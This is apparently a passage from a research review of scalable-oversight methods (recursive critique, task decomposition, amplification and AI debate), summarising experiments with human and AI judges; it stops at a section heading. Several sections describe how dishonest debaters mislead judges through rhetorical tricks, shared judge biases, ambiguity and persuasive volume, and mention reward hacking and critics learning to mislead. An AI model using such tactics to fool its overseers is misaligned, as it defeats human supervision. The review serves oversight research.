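People did better when they could see the model's work, and they usually did slightly better than the model itself. This is encouraging, since the judges were weaker than the model. But the higher levels of critique helped on only one of the two exams, so the results don't support the idea that judging keeps getting easier with each level.

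Wen, Lou and colleagues also made the task easier by removing questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Its attempts at the remaining questions tended to disagree, which alerts a judge that something is wrong. A judge gets no such warning when a model confidently repeats the same mistake. In tests where models critiqued their own answers, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right verdict only 1.1% of the time when both answers were wrong. Nobody trained a model to win the judges' approval either, so the experiment can't show whether the judges would stay as accurate under that training.

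### Splitting a long text when answering

Current models can split up problems themselves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model starts with little more than the text's length and opening. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces, calls copies of a model on them and collects their answers. The copies can make calls of their own if the researchers allow more than one level of calls.

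The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the pieces.

| Method | Questions about 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything at once | 0 (too long) | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Text kept outside, no copies | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| One level of copies | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Up to three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

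On the questions about documents, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model. A coding agent that stored the text in a file did slightly better (94). Calling copies of the model mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every entry or every pair of entries. These tasks are easy to divide, like the 2018 puzzles.

Splitting can also lower scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-Coder on questions about computer code, it scored 66 with no copies, 56 with one level of copies and 44 with three. They found that the model often made programming errors, and that extra levels spread these errors to more of the work.

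The way a task is split also matters. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 when it answered directly, 50.6 when it could split the problems as it liked, and 65.6 when the researchers also gave it hints on how to split them. In mathematics, splitting the problems its own way lowered its score from 26 to 5.6, but with the hints it scored 32. A person who understands a problem's structure can evidently still help a lot, but there may be no such person for problems beyond human ability.

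*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar design in which each subproblem gets a fresh context and only the answer goes back to the calling model. This saves memory, but it has a further drawback for oversight because the calling model can't detect a flaw in the discarded working.

### Training a model to do the splitting

A model might learn to split problems when people can't find a good way to do it. In an early attempt in 2019, Ought trained GPT-2 to break up questions such as which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system looked up the parts on Google and answered about 30% of such questions correctly.

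Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of a much larger model splitting up tasks. Its scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), one model copies a teacher model to learn how to divide web tasks into steps, and a second model carries out the steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) keeps the list of subtasks fixed and has the model being trained grade itself on each one. These projects aim to improve performance, and none has a person judging the pieces.

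*Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* proposes rewarding a model for splitting a task into pieces that a weaker model can do and a person can judge, provided that the combined answer is correct. This reward requires an answer key, so the model would have to learn on tasks that have one and then apply the skill to tasks that don't. The researchers ask whether doing each piece well guarantees a good combined answer, and whether the model would learn to cheat. So far they have published a position paper with a research plan.

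Even when a task is split well, the answers to its pieces still have to be combined. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the pieces of a vague research task still require judgment, and that existing methods can't combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Suppose ten subanswers each have a 90% chance of being right, and the conclusion needs all ten. The conclusion has a 35% chance of being right if their errors are independent, but the chance could be as high as 90% if all ten rest on the same assumption. A person who sees the pieces separately can't tell which case applies.

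*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision, rather than the task, among experts in different fields. This may suit tasks that have no natural parts.

### Splitting, distilling and human judgment

The name "iterated distillation and amplification" now covers methods whose differences matter for safety. Deep Cogito, an AI start-up, writes in the model card for *Cogito v1 preview* that it trains its models with iterated distillation and amplification, which it calls a "scalable and efficient alignment strategy for superintelligence". According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the company uses extra computing power to find better solutions, then trains the model to produce them directly. VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big, releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* adds that the model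 learns from its own chains of reasoning.

This keeps the loop of the 2018 proposal but apparently drops the person whose value judgments the model was supposed to learn. A model that learns from its own longer reasoning may become more capable without becoming easier to supervise. Deep Cogito seems to recognize this problem, since it writes in *Cogito v2 Preview* that it needs techniques to supervise systems much smarter than people.

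Experiments have mostly tested three things separately: splitting a problem when answering it, training a model to give the combined answer in one step, and relying on a person's judgment throughout.

| Work | Splits the problem | Trains a model to give the combined answer directly | Relies on human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 puzzles | Yes | Yes | No, a program did the splitting |
| Ought's experiments with people | Yes | No | Yes |
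| Book summaries | Yes, by a fixed rule | No | Yes, at each level |
| Recursive critiques | Only the evaluation | No | Yes |
| Recursive language models | Yes | No | No |
| Cogito models | No, they reason for longer | Yes | Not in the published descriptions |

Only the 2018 puzzle experiment combined splitting tasks with distillation. The model learned to answer harder questions than the program supervising it could answer alone, but the program was given a correct way to split them. Ought's judges had less information than the experts they judged. Only the recursive critique experiment had people supervising a model that was better than they were at the same questions, and it involved no training.

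None of these experiments used human judgment to train a model that was already better than its supervisors at a realistic task, so amplification's central promise remains untested. The results from film reviews and novels suggest that losing context when a task is split into pieces would be a serious obstacle.

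## Debate with human judges

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to settle whether lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and whether a human judge can tell who is lying. Several teams have since tested this by giving people a question with two possible answers, letting them read a debate, and checking how often they pick the right answer. Most also compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer without an opponent. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer about half the time.

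### Stories the judge could not read

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns on hard reading questions from QuALITY. The debates did not make judges more accurate, according to María Victoria Carro and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debates this short leave little or no room for replies, so they barely test whether repeated challenges expose a lie.

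Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with skilled human debaters, who could read and quote from a story that the judge could not see. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that the best possible judging would reach 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between consultancy and that maximum.

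The judges differed a lot in accuracy. The best two got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Picking out the best judges afterwards exaggerates their skill, but the choice of judge probably matters about as much as the choice of method. Judges were also overconfident. When they felt at least 95% sure of a verdict, they were right only 88% of the time.

When language models argued instead of people, debate lost its advantage. Judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy. The models quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for human debaters. They were also bad at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy easier to judge. Using models that argue poorly can therefore make debate look worse and consultancy look better.

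*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with better AI debaters and again hid the story from the judge. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Letting judges take part in the debate made no difference to their accuracy. When the researchers kept only the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. A developer could train on those verdicts alone, but would then have no signal on the questions that judges found hardest.

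Both experiments tested debate across an information gap rather than an ability gap.

### Judges who already had an opinion

People rarely have strong views about a story from QuALITY before they read it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, and recruited some judges with mainstream beliefs and some who were sceptical. This is close to the test for belief bias that Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018.

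Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptical judges and those with mainstream beliefs both gained about seven percentage points from debate. Consultancy did the most harm to judges with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, evidently because the adviser persuaded some of them to abandon correct views.

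The experiment included 448 debate sessions but only about 50 judges, who each took part in nearly nine sessions on average. Judges may also have learned from one debate how to handle the next.

### Ten topics and no hidden text

Carro and colleagues avoided that problem in October 2026 by showing each person only one debate or consultancy. They collected 507 human judgments and did not hide any text. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. The judges were members of the public without expertise in the topic.

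Each judge began by choosing between two general beliefs, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has built a reliable one. About half the judges held the false belief. The judges then chose between two more specific claims, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, or that it only funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Finally, they read three statements of up to 100 words from each side and chose again.

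| What judges saw | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than debate did. That confidence would be a harmful training signal, because a developer who trusted confident verdicts would trust wrong ones too.

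The debaters had no verified quotations, so either could invent a fact, and the researchers told judges not to look anything up. The judges' accuracy still rose, which is more encouraging than the same result would be with verified quotations.

But an accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss, and the samples are small. Judges were 9 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but a rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The two groups differ more clearly in how much their accuracy changed, though the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Judges with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but most of them were still wrong after reading the debate.

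The rise on related claims, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the data are also consistent with a true difference between those scores of more than 10 points in either direction.

The dishonest debater also had an unusually hard job. The rules assigned it a specific false claim and required it to argue from the false general belief as well. In one debate it had to argue that supersonic passenger flight had never worked, while its opponent described Concorde. A liar free to choose could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied about something less well known. The result therefore gives little evidence about which lies a debater trained to win would choose.

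The researchers wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts check them. Some are disputable. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but whether it has depends on what counts as an organ.

The gap between debaters and judges was partly one of knowledge, even though no text was hidden from the judges. The debaters knew about Concorde and many of the judges apparently did not, so an honest debater could help just by telling them. Carro and colleagues say their questions are hard because the content is specialized, and that answering them requires no long chain of reasoning. No judge in this experiment had to assess an argument that was too difficult to follow.

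### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI models. When they gave the models no instructions about what to believe, debate had mixed effects.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
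| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Every model except Gemma was more accurate after the debate than the human judges were, although the paper's title suggests that people are better suited to judging debates. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them.

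The small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. Much of the small models' decline in the table comes from debates in which the correct argument came second.

To get AI judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% to 8% after a debate and rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20% after a debate. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may simply have been following instructions, so the figures are poor evidence about how people with sincere false beliefs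 respond to debate.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

The main comparisons with human judges are surprisingly consistent.

| Experiment | Who argued | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 58% | 49% |

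Debate beats consultancy by about 10 points in every experiment except with the early AI debaters. But all these experiments use the same kind of consultancy, which may be too weak a baseline.

The researchers assign the consultant the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is also right half the time. A real AI system would normally give the answer it considers best. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the arguments for right answers and rejects 58% of those for wrong ones. With assigned answers, this judge is right 74% of the time, as in the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge is right 87% of the time, and a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 90% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 84% for debate, though debate might also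 improve if the debaters could choose their answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included an "open" consultancy of this kind, but with AI judges.

Assigning answers is still useful because scalable oversight is meant to work when a model argues for something false, and a consultant that is usually right would produce few such cases. But the average over right and wrong answers then measures how well a judge does when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so it shouldn't be read as the accuracy of ordinary preference training.

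A debate also gives the judge the case for both answers, which might help even if the debaters never responded to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a comparison that separates this effect from the effect of refutation. In double consultancy, the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer side by side, so if debate does better, the improvement comes from refutation. The 10-point advantage in the table can't be credited to refutation, because the single consultant never gave judges the other side of the case.

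### When most judges make the same mistake

A debater can learn to exploit a judge's systematic mistakes, as in the earlier example of a judge who believes that 91 is prime. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in a 2026 theoretical paper that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. Carro and colleagues report that the three suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a separate paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

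If the three members of a jury are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. With seven members, this rises to 71%. But if a debater finds a claim that fools 60% of people, a jury of three is right only 35% of the time and a jury of seven only 29%, so adding jurors from the same population makes a wrong verdict more likely.

The votes in Carro and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. The researchers formed the groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the members never served on a jury together. When votes were weighted by confidence, groups in which most members had started with the true general belief improved from 72% to 86% correct. Groups in which most had started with the false one improved from 19% to 44%, so they were still usually wrong. Compared with a simple majority, weighting made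 two more groups correct both before and after the debate, so the gain from debate was 14 groups with either method.

In another part of the experiment, discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy had risen from 52% to 63% after they read the debate, and it was 62% after 3 to 10 minutes of online chat, but they had become more confident. Requiring AI juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%, whereas panels of seven copies of one model got slightly worse. This supports the case for diversity, although the mixed panels were also told to play people of different backgrounds, and the experiment didn't test the two differences separately.

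None of these juries faced a debater who was looking for their shared mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer by building rhetorical tricks into one side's speeches. Their AI debaters argued about four detective stories that the judges hadn't read. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers had suspected. In most of the debates, one side made its speeches longer, used needless jargon or logical fallacies, or kept returning to its opening point. The 369 judges each read one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

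The tricks moved votes towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, so switching a trick from one side to the other changed the vote by about 17 points. There was too little data to show which tricks worked. Only 30% of judges could identify the side that had used a trick, and 48% of them voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges.

Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI models towards the trick and none away from it, so an arbitrary piece of jargon would probably have less effect. However, training would select debaters much more thoroughly, based on the judge's own verdicts. The experiment did not include debates in which both sides use the tricks. The tricks helped whoever used them, honest or not, so their effects might cancel out between two equally skilled debaters. Debate would then still work, but the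 judge would have to see past more rhetoric to find the evidence.

The study also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference may not be due to speaking order, because the order never changed within a story, and the two stories in which the true side spoke second may have been harder than the two in which it spoke first.

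AI debaters are likely to be good at this sort of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' opinions on British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more.

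These conversations had no opponent and no correct answer, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. The AI's advantage also seems to come from volume, as it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. A limit of 100 words per turn, like the one Carro and colleagues used, should remove much of this advantage.

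A word limit doesn't help people recognize a false claim, though. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied (0.05). In a debate, an opponent can point out the false claim, but the judge still has to act on the objection. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates with an AI judge and found that the losing side had often identified the flaw correctly.

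## Debate with weaker AI judges

Experiments with human judges are slow. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* needed over a thousand hours of people's time. Many researchers therefore use a weaker AI model as the judge and stronger models as the debaters. The weaker model stands in for a person supervising a system more capable than any person. AI judges are also worth studying in their own right, because developers already use models to grade other models' answers during training. Most of these studies instruct existing models to argue, without training them to debate, and measure how often the judge is right.

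### What a stand-in misses

Khan and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on stories that neither could read.

| Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate improved on unaided guessing by 28 points for both human and AI judges. But its lead over consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, was 10 points with people and 22 with AI, because the AI judges learned much less from the adviser. A study with only AI judges would therefore have greatly understated how much consultancy helps people. Carro and colleagues found that debate itself made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on AI judges.

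AI judges have some biases that people lack. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 debaters lower than their general ability would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text from their own family. People bring opinions to a debate, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* warns that an AI judge may be a poor substitute for a human one where those opinions matter. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier research found that only some biases of AI judges resemble human ones.

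*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared human and AI ratings of debate speeches, with more reassuring results. Some models agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. However, a model that rates speeches as people do can still make different mistakes about which side is right.

### Nine sets of questions

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and their co-authors at Google DeepMind ran the first broad test of debate with weaker AI judges. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, and every question had two possible answers. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the debaters and the judge saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four different models served as judge.

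Debate beat consultancy on all nine datasets when the researchers assigned the answers that the AIs argued for. Improving on the judge's unaided answers is a harder test, and on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, whether debate did so depended on which model was the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
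| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn anything from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so there was no capability gap between judge and debaters. Of the other two judges, which were fair tests, only one showed a statistically significant improvement, and it was small.

Many of the wrong verdicts came from the judge's own errors. The team examined 12 logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly and found that it had made a logical error in 11 of them. In another 12 debates, about common misconceptions, half of the wrong verdicts involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer. The researchers suspect that models judge debates poorly because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly, and they suggest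 training models specifically to judge debates.

### Revealing evidence and checking it

Debate looked better when the article was hidden from the judges, since every judge except Gemma was then more accurate after a debate than alone. But a judge that could read the article was more accurate still, so debate conveyed the article's contents imperfectly.

Kenton and colleagues also report that, in the earlier results on stories, verified quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations combined with arguments. If that is right, the judge benefited mainly from seeing parts of the story, and the arguments may even have hindered it. Additional rounds didn't help in that experiment or in the nine-task study, although they let debaters answer each other's points.

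Debate therefore helped when the debaters could see text that the judge could not, by bringing out evidence from that text. On questions without hidden text, where the debaters' only advantage was greater ability, debate helped little or not at all.

### Letting the models choose their answers

Kenton and colleagues also addressed the objection that consultancy is too easy to beat when half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. They selected consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself, and applied the same filter to one side of each debate. Judges were then about equally accurate with either method on questions without hidden text, but more accurate with consultancy on questions with hidden text.

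Equal accuracy can conceal an important difference, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
| Debate | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |

Both judges give 80 correct verdicts, but the judge rewards half as many wrong answers after debate. In the real results, judges likewise rejected the model's wrong answers much more often after a debate than after consultancy, and approved its right answers somewhat less often. That is probably a good trade for training, since approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

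An experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, published in February 2026, found the opposite, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. GPT-5-nano judged arguments by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments by Qwen3-8B. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. All debaters chose their own answers.

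The worst results came when two debaters each proposed a wrong solution. On programming problems with the GPT-5 models, the judge recognized this in 11% of cases after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

They later put much of the blame on faulty answer keys. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters returned ten, the judge approved, and the test marked all three as wrong. An audit, done mostly by AI models, found problems of some kind in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Faulty tests can't explain every result, though, because ARC-AGI puzzles have an exact answer and GPT-5-nano still judged single solutions less accurately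 after debate (72.6%) than after consultancy (78.0%). Debate led to more accurate judgments, by 80.1% to 75.0%, only when the models drafted four versions of each speech and used the best.

### Five pairs of models

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results with mostly stronger models. It used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. The two then exchange speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

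The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves every solution can still have high accuracy. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 74% accurate. An F1 score combines how often a given verdict is right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it, and macro-F1 averages the scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The judge that approves everything gets 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

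| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Wrong verdicts, consultancy → debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 19.5% → 12.1% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 19.2% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 30.3% → 19.3% | 100% → 100% |
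| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 18.1% → 16.9% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.6% → 22.4% | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a sample of correct verdicts. In the three pairs that improved, nearly all the benefit came from approving fewer wrong solutions. Wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and wrongful rejections hardly changed.

The gain for the first pair depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test, and the judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, debate's lead over consultancy shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure. When they also replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' model, the lead fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. The score after debate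 barely moved in any of these tests, so the lead shrank because the judge did better after consultancy.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is from the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

For example, one programming task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge approved the program after rerunning the examples from the problem statement. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tested the program with three nodes and a requested total of 3, and it built a tree with a total of 5.

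The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler problem. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to that input. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0, and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

Only three of the five pairs improved with debate, and they differed from the other two in the critic's lead over the judge. In the two that didn't improve, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that advantage doesn't explain why only three improved.

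Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the data can't show whether each matters separately. Both may just reflect the models' general capability. There were also only five pairs, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. Claude Opus classified the judges' behaviour from transcripts, and no person checked a sample of its classifications.

In the pairs that improved, debate brought the judge's score to within three points of the critic's, which is a good result if the critic is trying to be right. This critic was free to agree with the proposer and was not rewarded for winning. In the 2018 game, the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge, and these results don't show how well the judge would resist a critic that had learned to mislead it.

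### Selection as a stand-in for training

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, asked instead whether a proposer that keeps the solution that does best in debates is more likely to end up with a correct one. This setup is closer to what training does, and the judge doesn't have to be right every time, as long as it gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

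They used best-of-N at every stage of the debate:

1. The proposer drafts *n* solutions.
2. For each solution, the critic drafts *m* critiques and keeps the one that lowers the judge's score most.
3. The proposer keeps the solution that still has the highest score.
4. The researchers check whether that solution is correct.

Increasing *n* puts more pressure on the proposer to win, and increasing *m* puts more pressure on the critic. If *m* is 1, there is a critic but no selection among its critiques. The researchers drew 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each solution, then used this pool to calculate results for different values of *n* and *m*. When they added a rebuttal stage with 20 replies to each critique, one question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500.

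This invented case has two solutions and two critiques of each. The numbers are the judge's estimated probability that the solution is correct.

| Solution | No critic | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The proposer keeps the wrong solution without a critic, but keeps the right one when it receives an average critique. Choosing the strongest critique widens the gap between the scores but doesn't change which solution wins.

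The real results were similar. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as debater, a smaller Qwen model as judge, and 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong. Without a critic, selecting from more solutions to programming problems raised the judge's approval but made the chosen solution less likely to be correct. This is the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. Adding a critic reduced it on programming problems and on proofs in the formal language Lean. On ARC-AGI puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Giving the proposer more room to think, to match the length of a debate, did not produce the same benefit as debate on programming problems or puzzles, but it worked better than debate on Lean proofs.

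Optimizing the critic produced no measurable gain on any of the three kinds of task, but the experiments could have missed an effect. Stronger selection leaves fewer critiques, which makes the estimates noisier, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped by finding an input on which the program failed. On one problem, even the best critique gave no such input, and optimizing the critic made the results worse.

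A follow-up comment on the post adds another explanation. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the harshest one mostly added little. The condition with an unoptimized critic already had this benefit because it averaged over all 50 critiques. A training run limited to one critique per solution would lose it, so critique quality might matter more there.

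One of the published critiques also shows how little the judge may be checking. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique failed to find an error, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. A stronger critique tested a tree with a centre and two branches, each one step long, and the judge's estimate fell to 0%. The formula gives 6 steps for this tree, and the critique claimed that the right answer was 4. The right answer is 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. The program was therefore wrong, but the judge rejected it because of a critique that also got the answer wrong.

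### Where the results agree

The studies broadly agree that a single critique provides most of the benefit. Reducing debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference in the 2024 experiments. In the three pairs that improved in the May 2026 study, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99% of the time. For the Claude pair, leaving out rebuttals cut the estimated cost from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. Rebuttals may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that an extra rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard judge.

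Debate also seems to help most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B were probably too weak to follow the debaters, and judges as strong as the debaters gained little or nothing. It is not obvious whether a person judging a much more capable system could follow the debate well enough to benefit.

The studies agree less on whether the judge must check the critic's claims. Arcadia Alignment's main judge answered with a single word, so it couldn't write out a check, yet the critic still improved the choice of solutions. With a critic present, letting the judge reason first made little difference. Perhaps a judge that can't check individual claims can still be useful if critiques of wrong solutions sound more convincing on average than critiques of right ones. That would be an unreliable basis for training, because a critic rewarded for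 winning would learn to make its objections to right solutions sound convincing too.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and judge before using debate, to see whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing a correct answer and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers can do this for code and puzzles. On a task with no answer key, they can't measure whether the critic is better, so they would have to assume that its advantage carries over from tasks where they could.

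## Training models by debate

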